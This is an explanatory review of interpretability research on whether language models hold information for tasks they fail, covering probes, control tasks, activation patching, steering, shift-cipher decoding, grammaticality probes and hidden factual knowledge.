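# Do language models contain the information for tasks they fail? Evidence from probes and interventions

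## How language models are trained and how their contents are tested

A language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. Developers train it by adjusting its weights, the numbers inside the network, until it assigns high probability to text that people wrote. Models trained this way can answer questions, translate and write programs, but they also make mistakes, sometimes on tasks that look easy, such as counting how often a letter occurs in a word.

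A language model may give a wrong answer because it lacks the information the task needs, or because it holds that information in some internal state and still outputs something else. The difference matters in practice because a small correction near the output can fix the answer only if the model has already computed it.

Researchers have two main ways to test whether a model that fails a task lacks the information for it or has the information but doesn't use it. They train probes, which are small classifiers that predict a property, such as the right answer, from the model's internal states. Or they intervene by changing an internal state and recording whether the output changes. Much of the disagreement in the field is about what a positive result from either method shows.

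### From next-token training to an answer

A model predicts a text of n tokens, x₁ to xₙ, one token at a time. Training minimises a loss, the negative logarithm of the probability of the whole text, which splits into one term per token:

L = −[log p(x₁) + log p(x₂ | x₁) + … + log p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)]

The vertical bar means "given". If a model assigns probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.1 to the three tokens of a text, the loss is about 3.2, and the third token contributes 2.3 of that because it was unlikely. This procedure is called autoregressive maximum-likelihood training, or next-token training for short. A base model is one that has had this training and no later tuning on instructions or rewards.

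Every term in the sum conditions on the true preceding tokens, even where the model would have written something else. This is called teacher forcing. When the model generates text, it conditions on its own earlier output instead, including any mistakes. Teacher forcing can also impair learning, most clearly in tasks like finding a path through a graph, where the true earlier tokens reveal the next step.

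The loss doesn't measure correctness. Minimising it is equivalent to minimising the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of mismatch, between the distribution of the training text and the model's own. *The Stepwise Informativeness Assumption* (Gonzàlez I Català, Montañez and colleagues, 2026) sets out this standard result, then tests whether models become more correct as they become more certain. Along each written solution to a set of grade-school maths problems, the paper correlates the model's uncertainty about its answer with the improbability it assigned to the right one. For the base version of Gemma-2-9B, an open model from Google, the correlation was −0.30, meaning that the right answer tended to become less probable as the model grew more certain. After instruction tuning, the correlation was 0.64. But the base version of Qwen2.5-14B, from Alibaba, had a correlation of 0.78 without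 instruction tuning. So next-token training alone can produce a link between certainty and correctness, though the loss doesn't require one.

A language model processes text through a stack of layers to predict the next token. Each layer produces a vector, called the hidden state, at each token position. Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, has 32 layers, and each hidden state has 4,096 numbers. The last step, called the readout, takes the dot product of the final hidden state h at the last position with a fixed vector for each token in the vocabulary. This gives one score per token, called a logit, and a formula then turns the logits into probabilities.

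For a yes-or-no question, let u be the YES vector minus the NO vector. The margin m = u · h is then the YES logit minus the NO logit. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) point out in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* that if the model may output only those two tokens, its answer depends only on the sign of m. The answers are right only if the direction u picks up the relevant property and zero falls between the margins of the true cases and those of the false ones. The thousands of other directions in h have no influence at this last step, whatever information they carry.

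A language model can "have the information" in at least three senses. Its weights may store a fact, so that some prompt would elicit it. A probe may be able to decode the fact from a hidden state on a particular prompt. Or the model may use the fact, in the sense that changing that part of the hidden state changes the output. A fact stored in the weights, such as the location of the Colosseum, can be absent from the hidden states while the model processes a badly worded question. A probe can also decode a number that the weights never stored, because the number was in the prompt.

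### Why presence is too weak a test

For most tasks, the hidden state trivially contains the answer, because different prompts almost surely produce different states and the state therefore identifies the prompt. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves this for the final hidden state at the last token in standard transformers, the design behind most language models. The proof assumes that the model's components are smooth, which makes the network a smooth function of its weights. It shows that collisions, where two prompts produce the same state, occur only for a negligibly small set of weight values, which random initialisation almost surely misses and gradient descent doesn't enter. Someone could still create a collision deliberately, for instance by giving two tokens the same vector. The team found no collisions in billions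 of comparisons on six models.

The last hidden state for the prompt "48 × 73 =" identifies the prompt, and the prompt fixes the product, 3,504. In that sense the state contains the answer. But the theorem already holds at initialisation, so the same is true of a network with random weights, which cannot multiply. The difficulty lies in computing the information from the state. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) treats the input as fully determined by the hidden states and studies how to compute it efficiently.

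Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) had given the same warning earlier, in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*. Their argument uses mutual information, which is how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. The data-processing inequality states that no computation on an input can increase its mutual information with anything else. They applied this to BERT, an early language model, and showed that its hidden states hold exactly as much information about a sentence's grammar as the sentence itself. They concluded that probing may not be well grounded, at least until someone defines how easy the information has to be to extract.

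A definition was already to hand. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, start from an intercepted message in cipher. With unlimited computing power a reader could break the cipher, so in Shannon's sense the ciphertext is as informative as the plain text. For a reader with ordinary means it is worth nothing. They therefore fix a family V of permitted predictors, for example all linear classifiers, and define the remaining uncertainty about Y after seeing X as the best average log-loss that any member of V achieves:

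Hᵥ(Y | X) = minimum over f in V of the average of −log f[X](Y)

Usable information is how much seeing X reduces a predictor's uncertainty about Y. It is written Iᵥ(X → Y) = Hᵥ(Y) − Hᵥ(Y | X), where Hᵥ(Y) is the uncertainty without X and Hᵥ(Y | X) is the uncertainty with it. If the right answer is YES half the time, the uncertainty without X is one bit. If the best linear classifier then uses the hidden state to put probability 0.9 on the right answer in every case, about 0.15 bits of uncertainty remain, so the hidden state carries about 0.85 usable bits. Unlike mutual information, usable information can grow through computation. Deciphering a message increases it, as do a network's layers when they turn "48 × 73" into a form from which a simple predictor can extract 3,504.

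In *Conditional probing*, Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021) used this theory to reply to Pimentel and colleagues that estimating mutual information was never the goal of probing. That seems right, but it makes the findings depend on the choice of V, which Hewitt and colleagues treat as a hypothesis about how the model encodes the property. Linear predictors are a sensible default for questions about the output, since the readout is also linear. They are less obviously right for a middle layer, because the layers above it are nonlinear and may use information that a linear probe misses.

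### Probes and their controls

A typical probe is a logistic regression. A researcher runs the model on a few thousand labelled cases and saves the hidden state at one layer and one position. The researcher then fits the probe to predict the labels from the hidden states on part of the data and tests it on the rest. The usual score is the AUROC, the chance that the probe ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking.

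A probe with enough capacity can score highly by learning the task on its own. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured this with a dummy task. They randomly assigned each word in the vocabulary one of 45 parts of speech and kept it the same wherever the word occurred. A probe can succeed at this task only by recognising words and memorising their assigned labels. On ELMo, a language model from 2018, a linear probe reached 97.2% on the real parts of speech and 71.2% on the random ones. A probe with one hidden layer reached 97.3% and 92.8%. They call the difference between the two scores selectivity, which was 26.0 points for the linear probe and 4.5 for the larger one. Accuracy on the real parts of speech alone would not show that the larger probe was much better at learning arbitrary labels.

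Pimentel and colleagues argue against restricting the probe. If the aim is to estimate mutual information, they say, the best probe is the one that scores highest, and it doesn't matter whether the probe learns the task or reads the answer directly from the hidden state. They are correct about mutual information. But a probe that can learn to multiply will recover the product from any hidden state that identifies the factors, whether or not the model computed it, so the probe must still be restricted if the aim is to explain a model's failures.

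Control tasks have since become routine. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) presents selectivity as the baseline for probe accuracy, and researchers now design the dummy labels to test for the shortcut they suspect. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) examines hidden states from a model's written reasoning, some of which recover the right answer when copied into another run. Earlier states recover it more often, so a probe trained to predict which states succeed could do well by detecting only their position. The study therefore trained control probes on labels shuffled among states at the same position. The real probes had a higher AUROC than the controls, by an average of 0.28 for one model and 0.26 for the other.

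The review goes too far, though, in treating high selectivity as a sign that the hidden state encodes the property itself. A dummy task measures how much a probe can memorise, but it doesn't control for labels that correlate with visible features of the text. If wrong answers tend to be short, a probe that reads length will seem to detect truth. When Villuri and colleagues asked models to write out conclusions, ten surface features of the text, such as length and format, predicted correctness about as well as hidden-state probes did, and better in some comparisons.

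Several other controls help detect such shortcuts. One is to test the probe on kinds of problem absent from its training data, such as a new logical structure rather than just new sentences with a familiar one. Another is to train a classifier on the text alone, or a probe on hidden states from a prompt with the premises removed. If either scores as well as the original probe, the original may have been relying on plausibility. Conditional probing makes a related comparison. Hewitt and colleagues train one probe on a baseline plus the hidden state and another on the baseline alone, and the difference in performance measures what the hidden state adds. For parts of speech, they found that information absent from the isolated word persists into much deeper layers than the ordinary comparison had suggested.

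The most relevant baseline for claims about hidden information is the model's own output, including its logits. A model may answer YES to everything and still give YES a larger margin over NO in the true cases than in the false ones. A probe that separates those cases then finds nothing that wasn't already in the logits. It is hard to assess a claim that a model contains information that its output doesn't without making this comparison.

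### Changing the hidden state

Probes can't show whether a model uses the information they find, so researchers test this by overwriting part of the model's computation. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes the standard procedure with two prompts, "The Louvre is in" and "The Colosseum is in". The researcher runs the first prompt and saves its hidden states, then runs the second while replacing one chosen state with the saved one, and checks how far the logits move from "Rome" towards "Paris". Repeating this over layers and positions shows where information about the landmark affects the answer. The method detects only the effects of what differs between the prompts, so it misses the parts of the model that handle English grammar or the fact that the answer is a city.

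The direction of copying determines what the experiment tests. Copying a state from a run that works into one that fails tests whether that state is sufficient to restore the answer, while copying in the other direction tests whether it is necessary. If the output needs both states A and B, restoring only one does nothing, but damaging either breaks the answer. If either state is enough, restoring one restores the answer, and damaging one has no visible effect because the other still produces it. Real models contain such backups, and Heimersheim and Nanda cite a case in which they compensated for about 70% of a removed component's contribution.

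Ablation needs no second prompt. It sets a hidden state, or one direction in it, to zero or to its average. Researchers often fit a probe, delete the direction it found, and check whether accuracy drops to determine whether the model needed the property. Jiang (2026) shows in *Refit the Probe* that this test can't prove either answer. Suppose a hidden state stores the same bit y twice, as (y, y), and the probe reads the first coordinate. Deleting that coordinate leaves (0, y), and a newly fitted probe can still read y just as accurately from the second. Whether the model's accuracy drops depends only on which copy its later layers read.

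Jiang found this pattern in small networks trained on formal tasks. In a network that tracks how deeply brackets are nested, deleting the probe's direction reduced task accuracy by nearly a third, yet a refitted probe still scored 100%. On two other tasks, keeping a running parity of bits and composing permutations, deleting one direction reduced accuracy by at most 4.9%, which would ordinarily have counted as evidence that the network did not use the property. Jiang then kept fitting probes and deleting their directions until linear probes fell to chance or 100 directions had been deleted. In nine of ten combinations of network and task, deleting all those directions removed between 78% and 98% of the accuracy above chance. Deleting the same number of random directions removed at most 3.9%.

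Results for the tenth combination varied widely between training runs. In one run, the network lost no accuracy after the deletion, even though a newly trained probe did no better than chance. Perhaps the network stored the parity in a nonlinear form, which this kind of deletion does not remove. This result gives a reason to doubt that a model can use only what a linear probe can read.

Steering adds a fixed vector v to the hidden state h, replacing it with h + αv, where α sets the strength. The vector is often the average hidden state on one kind of prompt minus the average on another. Nadaf (2026), in *Steerable but Not Decodable*, built such vectors from prompts with and without worked examples, for twelve simple tasks on six models. Nadaf compared their effect with the logit lens, which applies the model's own readout to the hidden states of earlier layers, as if the network stopped there.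 The lens was expected to sometimes recover the answer where steering failed, and this happened in 3 of 72 combinations of model and task. In 10 combinations, steering worked although the lens recovered almost none of the answers at any layer. On naming capitals, the base version of Llama-3.1-8B reached 88.0% with the vector, while in runs without it the lens ranked the right token in its top ten in at most 5.6% of cases.

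Some of that gap probably comes from the scoring. A steered answer counted as right if it appeared anywhere in up to five generated tokens, but the lens was read at only one position. At the last layer, the lens gives the model's own ranking of next tokens, and even after steering it recovered at most 7.8% of the capitals, which suggests that many steered answers began later than the first generated token. The lens is also a weak reader, since a small nonlinear probe, checked against a control task, recovered the answer in five of the ten combinations. In the other five, none of Nadaf's readers recovered it, and the most likely explanation is Nadaf's own, that the vector acts as an instruction which later layers carry out. Successful steering is therefore good evidence that the weights can produce the answer, but poor evidence that the unsteered hidden state already held it.

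### Three regimes in a toy model

A model whose hidden states contain only two numbers is enough to distinguish the possible failures. Suppose it judges whether conclusions are valid, and its hidden state is (3, 1) for every valid case and (3, −1) for every invalid one, so the second number encodes whether the conclusion is valid.

Suppose the readout direction is (1, 1). The YES-minus-NO margin is then 3 + 1 = 4 for valid cases and 3 − 1 = 2 for invalid ones. Both are positive, so the model always answers YES and scores 50% on a balanced test. But every valid case ranks above every invalid one, so the margin has an AUROC of 1. Subtracting 3 from each margin gives 1 and −1, which makes every answer correct. This model is miscalibrated, meaning its output separates valid from invalid cases and only its threshold is wrong.

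With the readout (1, 0), both margins are 3. The model still answers YES every time, but the AUROC of the margin is now 0.5, and shifting the threshold cannot separate the cases. A probe that reads the second coordinate still separates them perfectly. The verdict is concealed here, and correcting the answers requires access to the hidden state or a change to the readout.

If valid and invalid cases both had the hidden state (3, 0), neither the margin nor any probe would separate them. Villuri and colleagues, who drew these distinctions while studying a real model that answered YES to every logic question, call this third regime "absence". "Undetected" is a safer word, because a linear probe can miss information that is present. Suppose a case is valid when its two coordinates have the same sign, so that (1, 1) and (−1, −1) are valid while (1, −1) and (−1, 1) are not. Every linear probe then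 has an AUROC of exactly 0.5, even though multiplying the two coordinates gives the answer.

Interventions on the toy model need the same care. In the miscalibrated version, patching the second coordinate of a valid case into an invalid one raises the margin from 2 to 4, but the answer stays YES. The change in margin shows that the model uses the verdict, though an experimenter who recorded only answers would conclude that it doesn't. In the concealed version, the same patch leaves the margin at 3 because the verdict is unused. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) reports that in real models, too, the choice of metric and of how to corrupt the prompt could lead to different interpretations.

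Real models seldom fall exactly into one regime. The margin may rank cases fairly well and a probe somewhat better. The difference between their AUROCs then estimates how much information is concealed, and the distance of the margins from zero shows how badly the threshold is placed. Villuri and colleagues' prediction that no repair will work in the undetected regime holds for repairs that only read or rescale what is already in the hidden state. But a model that writes out intermediate steps does more computation, which can create usable information that wasn't in the hidden state when the question ended.

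## Shift ciphers and grammar: where probable text and correct text differ

Next-token training teaches a model which text is probable, but the right answer to a question is sometimes improbable. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Embers of Autoregression*, make the strongest case that many errors come from this mismatch. They treat a language model as a next-word predictor that people use for other tasks. They predict that, even on tasks with exactly one right answer, a model will do worse when the task is rare in internet text, when the right output is improbable and, to a lesser degree, when the input is improbable.

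### A cipher worked by hand

Their running example is the shift cipher, which replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places later in the alphabet, going back to a after z. Internet forums use a shift of 13, or rot-13, to hide spoilers. To decode "bjy" from rot-13, number the letters from 1 to 26, subtract 13 from each, and add 26 if the result is below 1:

b is 2, and 2 − 13 + 26 = 15, which is o

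j is 10, and 10 − 13 + 26 = 23, which is w

y is 25, and 25 − 13 = 12, which is l

When McCoy and colleagues used a shift cipher to encode the sentence "Are they now building a bridge of their owl?", GPT-4 decoded the last word as "own" instead of "owl". Decoding takes the same steps for any word and any shift, so it shouldn't matter how common the word is.

Bayes' rule shows how a probable wrong answer can win:

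P(output | input) ∝ P(input | output) × P(output)

The factor P(input | output) describes the cipher, and P(output) is how probable the answer is as ordinary text. The word "owl" encodes as "bjy" and "own" as "bja", so with perfect knowledge of the cipher, the probability of "bjy" given "own" is zero, and "own" is ruled out however probable it is as text. If a model has learned the cipher imperfectly, it might give "bjy" a probability of 0.9 given "owl" and 0.01 given "own". If "own" is also 1,000 times as probable as "owl" after "a bridge of their", then "own" becomes about 11 times as probable as "owl" (10 to 0.9).

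McCoy and colleagues claim only that a system trained to predict text should make the errors that computing these two factors separately would produce. They don't claim that models actually compute them this way. They also claim that improbable tasks are harder for models, not that models can't do them.

### The 2023 results

The team tested GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, on 100 sentences from news articles. They also made improbable versions by replacing some words with unlikely ones and shuffling the order. GPT-4 decoded 51% of the news sentences from rot-13 but only 13% of the improbable ones.

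The differences between shifts were larger. On the news sentences, GPT-4 scored 82% with a shift of 1 and 76% with a shift of 3, but 2% with a shift of 2. It scored at least 50% on shifts of 1, 3 and 13, and below 3% on every other shift. Those three are the most common shifts in C4, a large collection of web text. A shift of 13 is by far the most common of them, but GPT-4 did better on the other two. The team suggests that GPT-4's training data may have differed from C4.

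A rare task might also be harder for some other reason, so a comparison from sorting is more convincing. Mentions of alphabetical order are about 150 times as common in C4 as mentions of reverse alphabetical order, and GPT-4 sorted 80% of word lists correctly in alphabetical order but only 32% in reverse. For numbers, ascending and descending order are about equally common, and GPT-4 scored 82% and 80%. The reversed word lists were therefore not hard simply because they required sorting backwards. The cipher errors also don't seem to come from ignorance of spelling, since GPT-4 correctly spelled 99.9% of 1,000 words that it receives as single tokens.

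The wrong answers fit the theory. The "owl" sentence came from a set in which the team replaced one word in each news sentence with a similar but implausible word. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 both restored the original, more likely word more often than they gave the correct one. GPT-4 could barely decode text with a shift of 10, and sometimes wrote famous lines instead, including the opening of Hamlet's "To be or not to be" speech.

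### Later models

McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, have since repeated some of the tests on o1-preview, a newer OpenAI model with extra training to write a long chain of thought before answering. The gap between common and rare shifts shrank. The model did about as well with a shift of 12 as with 13 when the output was probable, and did worse with 12 only when the output was less probable. But output probability still mattered at least as much as before. Accuracy on ciphers ranged from 47% for the least probable outputs to 92% for the most probable, a difference of 45 points, compared with 38 points for GPT-4.

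*Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks* (Musawi and Lu, 2025) found the same effect in GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model without the extra reasoning training. With a shift of 9, GPT-4o decoded 68% of short texts made of English words and 32% of those made of nonsense words. With a shift of 3, the figures were 100% and 28%.

Models trained to reason can decode nearly all rare shifts, at least when the answer is probable text. *Strategy-Induct* (Chen, Huang and Chen, 2026) tested all 25 shifts on seven-letter strings that are probable as text. OpenAI's o3-mini decoded 98.4% of them at its highest reasoning setting, compared with 79.5% for GPT-4o and 44.2% for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. The paper didn't test improbable strings. *Can Large Language Models Understand Caesar Cipher?* (Sweigart, 2026) reports an informal check in which chat models from OpenAI, DeepSeek and Google all decoded a rot-13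 message, but this message was also probable text, an ordinary English sentence, and rot-13 is the most common shift.

Chen and colleagues also raised Llama's accuracy from 44.2% to 61.4% without showing it any right answers. They had it write strategies for three encoded examples and turn these into general instructions. At least some of its earlier errors must therefore have come from failing to use what it had already learned. The method isn't reliable, though, and it lowered the score of GPT-4o mini, a smaller OpenAI model, from 77.4% to 66.6%.

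### Correct steps, wrong answers

Sometimes a model writes down everything it needs and still gets the answer wrong. Musawi and Lu asked GPT-4o to write a table mapping each letter to its replacement, then the encoded or decoded text. Almost all the tables were in a valid format, and every valid one was correct. But for English words with a shift of 9, only 2% of the final texts were right. Musawi and Lu suggest that GPT-4o had memorised the tables instead of working them out. Even if so, that doesn't explain why it failed to apply a correct table it had just written.

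Prabhakar, Griffiths and McCoy (2024), in *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought*, measured how often this happens when GPT-4 decodes a word in writing, one letter at a time. They tested it on 100 common words, such as "mariner", and 100 nonsense strings, such as "xcbrouw", all encoded with a shift of 4. GPT-4 decoded every letter correctly for 21 of the nonsense strings, but gave a wrong final answer for 14 of those 21. It decoded every letter correctly for 26 of the common words, and gave a wrong final answer for 7 of those.

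The bias towards probable text could also help. After making a mistake in the steps, GPT-4 still gave the right final answer for 34 of the common words, but for only one nonsense string. For example, if the word is STAY but a mistake in the last step makes the steps spell out S, T, A, Z, a model that favours probable text may still write STAY. The same bias would cause an error if the word were STAZ.

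GPT-4 could do the arithmetic. It averaged 32% accuracy across shifts when it decoded letters step by step, but was nearly perfect on an equivalent task that used numbers instead of letters. Prabhakar and colleagues conclude that it had the core reasoning abilities for the cipher. However, the number task removes two possible sources of error, the need to know the alphabet and competition from familiar words, so it can't show which of them caused the failures.

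This is good evidence that probability biases a model's answers, but it doesn't show whether the hidden states contained the right letters when the model wrote the wrong ones. GPT-4 may have decoded "bjy" badly, so that the hidden states held only a weak signal for "owl", which the probability of "own" outweighed. Or its middle layers may have computed "owl" correctly before later layers replaced it with "own". The output would be the same in both cases, and much the same if the model used a collection of heuristics, like those researchers have found in models that add numbers.

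When Prabhakar and colleagues told GPT-4 to work through the letters but write an asterisk in place of each one, its accuracy fell to about what it had been with no steps. This is evidence against silent decoding, at least in GPT-4. A direct test would use probes and patching on a model with accessible hidden states, in cases where the model writes a wrong letter.

### Grammatical sentences and probable sentences

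Researchers have looked inside models for a similar distinction between grammatical sentences and probable ones. "The key to the cabinets are on the table" is ungrammatical because "key" is singular. But people often make this mistake, so the sentence may well be more probable than a grammatical one about something unusual. The probability a model gives a sentence depends on its grammar, how common its words are, and how plausible its meaning is.

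In *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models*, Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) tested whether hidden states separate grammaticality from these other influences. They took 50,000 sentences from newspaper articles and books, and damaged a copy of each by inserting random words, deleting words or shuffling five neighbouring ones. Claude Opus 4.6 judged about 94% of a sample of the damaged sentences ungrammatical. For six base models with 1 to 9 billion parameters, they trained a linear probe on the hidden state at the last token to tell originals from damaged copies. They compared the probe with sentence probability, measured as the average log-probability per token.

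The tests used sentences that linguists had labelled or constructed, whose errors were much subtler than those in the training data. One test set, BLiMP, consists of pairs such as "The cats licked themselves" and "The cats licked itself". When the team pooled all the BLiMP sentences, sentence probability from Gemma-2-9B had an AUROC of 0.58, compared with 0.79 for the probe. The probe also had a higher AUROC than sentence probability in the other five models, and on two other English test sets.

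The gap was smaller for comparisons within each pair of sentences. Gemma-2-9B gave the grammatical sentence a higher probability in 75% of pairs, and the probe scored it higher in 88%. The two sentences share most of their words, so the effects of word frequency and topic largely cancel out. The model's output therefore reflects grammar, but other influences outweigh it when the sentences are unrelated. In the toy model with a concealed verdict, by contrast, the output carried no information about the right answer.

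Sentence probability did better than the probe on some kinds of error. On pairs that tested ellipsis, where a sentence leaves out words that the reader can supply, sentence probability was right 82% of the time for Gemma-2-9B, compared with 74% for the probe. Sentence probability also did better on Dutch pairs in all four models tested on other languages.

Wang and colleagues present evidence that the probe isn't just a better estimate of probability. It did worse than sentence probability at telling plausible sentences, such as "The actor won the award", from implausible ones, such as "The actor won the battle". The rank correlation between the probe's score and sentence probability was between 0.09 and 0.47 across models and English test sets. Adding sentence probability as an input didn't consistently improve the probe. This may be because the hidden states already contain much of that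 information. Another linear probe predicted sentence probability from them, explaining 51% to 73% of its variance.

The probe, trained only on English sentences, also worked in other languages. For Gemma-2-9B in Swedish, the AUROC rose from 0.66 with sentence probability to 0.83 with the probe. In Chinese, it rose from 0.58 to 0.67. In Russian, sentence probability was slightly worse than guessing, at 0.47, while the probe reached 0.65. The probe is therefore unlikely to rely only on particular English words. But the gains were much smaller for the smallest model, Llama-3.2-1B, where they were 0.02 or less in Dutch, Italian, Japanese and Chinese.

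The comparison favours the probe in one respect, because the probe was trained on labelled examples and sentence probability uses none. A classifier trained on the text of the same sentences, or on sentence probability together with word frequencies, would be a stricter baseline. For every model and English test set, the probe was also more accurate than the model's own yes-or-no judgements after a few worked examples. Some of that gap may be because the smaller models had difficulty following the prompt, since their accuracy on BLiMP was close to chance.

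Wang and colleagues didn't change any hidden states, so their results show that grammaticality can be decoded from those states, not that the models use it. The models may well use it, since it would help them predict the next word, even though next-token training never requires them to judge whether a sentence is grammatical. Researchers could test this by moving hidden states along the probe's direction partway through a sentence and checking whether grammatical continuations become more probable.

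## Facts that a model ranks correctly but does not state

The grammar experiments scored the same sentences from both hidden states and output probabilities. The same comparison works for facts, with candidate answers to a question in place of sentences.

Researchers had suspected for years that models hold more facts than they state. Probes on GPT-J and other models of the early 2020s were slightly more reliable than the models' own answers, although most disagreements occurred when either the probe or the answer was uncertain. Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Know More Than They Show*, improved error detection by reading hidden states at the tokens of the exact answer, but found that their probes generalised only between tasks that need similar skills. These studies mostly tested whether a probe could tell right statements from wrong ones. That is a weak test of knowledge,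 because a model can encode that an answer is doubtful without encoding a better one.

### Counting right–wrong pairs

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, proposed a stricter test. They take one question, collect many plausible answers, and give each a score. The model's knowledge of the fact, K, is the share of right–wrong pairs in which the right answer has the higher score:

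K = (pairs in which the right answer scores higher) / (all right–wrong pairs)

Suppose a question has one right answer and four wrong ones. If the model gives the right answer a probability of 0.05 and the wrong ones 0.40, 0.20, 0.02 and 0.01, the right answer scores higher than two of the four wrong ones, so K is 0.5. If a probe gives the right answer 0.6 and the wrong ones 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, the right answer scores higher than all four, so K is 1. K therefore depends on how the answers are scored as well as on the model. Gekhman and colleagues say that a model has hidden knowledge of a set of facts if some score from its hidden states gives a higher average K than every score from its output probabilities, by a statistically significant margin.

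K resembles the AUROC, but it compares only answers to the same question. A score that measured only question difficulty could have a high AUROC across a whole dataset. Its K would be 0, because all answers to a question would get the same score and no right answer would score higher than a wrong one.

The team tested the instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B on about 1,700 questions. The questions asked who someone is married to, who wrote a book, which company makes a product, or which label represents a musician. The answers are hard to guess, and each question has only one right answer. For each question, the team generated one answer by picking the model's most likely token at each step, and 1,000 more by random sampling. Another language model judged which answers were right. For 64% of questions, the reference answer wasn't among the samples, so the team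 added it by hand.

The three output scores were the probability of the model writing the answer, the same probability adjusted for length, and P(True). P(True) is the probability that the model responds "correct" when asked whether a proposed answer to the question is correct. The hidden-state score came from a linear probe trained on separate questions that the model had answered correctly. For each question, the training data consisted of one right answer and one wrong answer sampled from the same model. Training on questions the model failed might have taught the probe to detect whether the model had information about the topic, instead of which answer was right.

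A question about the Volvo B58 shows how far the scores can differ. The B58 is a bus made by Volvo Buses, but BMW makes an engine with the same name. Gemma gave these scores to six answers to the question of which company produces the Volvo B58:

| Answer | Right? | Output probability | P(True) | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | yes | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
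| BMW Group | no | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | no | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| BMW | no | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | no | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| Pairs ranked correctly | | 3 of 8 | 5 of 8 | 8 of 8 |

Gemma never wrote "Volvo Buses" in 1,000 samples, but the probe ranked it first. The probe still gave it less than a 50% chance of being right, and scored "Volvo" and "BMW Group" almost the same. K gives a correct ranking the same credit however small the difference in scores.

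### How much the samples missed

The probe had a higher average K than all three output scores for every model and question type. It beat the best output score by an average of 40%, ranging from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma. These are relative differences, so a rise in K from 0.50 to 0.70 would count as 40%.

For 56% of questions, all 1,000 sampled answers were wrong. For 9% of all questions, the model never produced the reference answer, but the probe ranked it above every wrong answer. The figure was 7.2% when counting only those questions where the model also gave the reference answer a probability below 0.01. Wrong candidates outnumbered right ones by about 60 to 1, so lucky rankings explain little of this result.

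Using the probe to choose answers improved accuracy by much less than the gap in K. The models were right 21.2% of the time when they generated the most likely token at each step. Choosing the most probable of the 1,000 samples raised this to 22.3%, and choosing the one the probe scored highest raised it to 23.7%. For Gemma, which had the largest gap in K, the probe's choice was right 23.7% of the time and the most probable sample 23.2%. K counts every correctly ordered pair, including those far down the list, but a right answer must rank first to be chosen. When the team added the reference answers by hand, the probe's average accuracy rose to 32.0%, so most of the potential gain lay in answers that the models didn't produce.

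The probe reads the hidden state after the model has processed a question and a candidate answer, so it tests whether the model can recognise a right answer when given one. It doesn't show that "Volvo Buses" was in any hidden state when Gemma wrote "BMW". A correction near the output couldn't have fixed that answer unless something had first supplied "Volvo Buses" as a candidate. In the toy model with a concealed verdict, by contrast, the right answer was already in the state that the readout used.

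The wording of the answers may also have helped the probe. The right answers in its training data exactly matched the names in the reference dataset, while the wrong ones were sampled at a setting that makes unusual text more likely. The probe could have learned how proper names are usually written, which would favour a reference answer added by hand. The three output scores don't control for this, but a comparison with a classifier trained only on the text of the questions and answers would.

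### Which output score to beat

Hidden knowledge is measured as the difference between an internal score and an output score, so a poor output score can make a model appear to have it. P(True) was the best output score for all three models and every type of question, and Llama's gap would have been considerably larger with only the other two output scores. Some of the knowledge that a model doesn't state can therefore be obtained from its output by asking it to check an answer instead of producing one.

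*Are LLMs Really Not Knowledgeable?* (Tao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that when models answer wrongly or say they are unsure, the right answer is often among the most probable tokens. The paper proposes a measure, Hits@k, that gives models credit in these cases. It also reports that prompts which let a model say it is unsure can suppress right answers that the model has little confidence in. These facts are missing from the answers but visible in the logits, so they aren't hidden in Gekhman and colleagues' sense. A high-ranking token also doesn't always show knowledge, because a model that knows only that the answer is a French city will give several French cities a high probability.

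The choice of baseline matters for multiple-choice questions too. In *Correctness Is a Direction*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) take 50 questions with known answers. For each question, they subtract the average hidden state for the wrong answers from the hidden state for the right one. They then average these differences to get a correctness direction. They score each new answer by the dot product of its hidden state with this direction, and choose the highest-scoring answer.

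There are two common ways to get the model's own choice from its output. Cloze scoring presents the question without the options and compares the probabilities of the answers as continuations. Lettered scoring lists the options as A, B, C and D and compares the probabilities of the letters. Cloze scoring has the same weakness as sentence probability in the grammar tests, because a right answer in rare words can score lower than a wrong one in common words. With lettered scoring, the model can compare the options, and an answer's score no longer depends on how probable its wording is.

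Armstrong and colleagues tested Gemma-2-2B on a set of school science questions. It scored 44.4% with cloze scoring and 66.5% with the direction. They suggest that the model's internal representation contains more information about correctness than its output reflects.

A probe that beats cloze scoring does not by itself show that the model's output fails to reveal the right answer. Cloze scoring measures how probable an answer is as text, and the output might still reveal the right answer when the model chooses among lettered options or rates whether an answer is true, a score called P(True). This objection is weaker for Gekhman and colleagues, who included P(True). But P(True) rates one answer at a time, and none of their output scores lets the model compare the candidates side by side.

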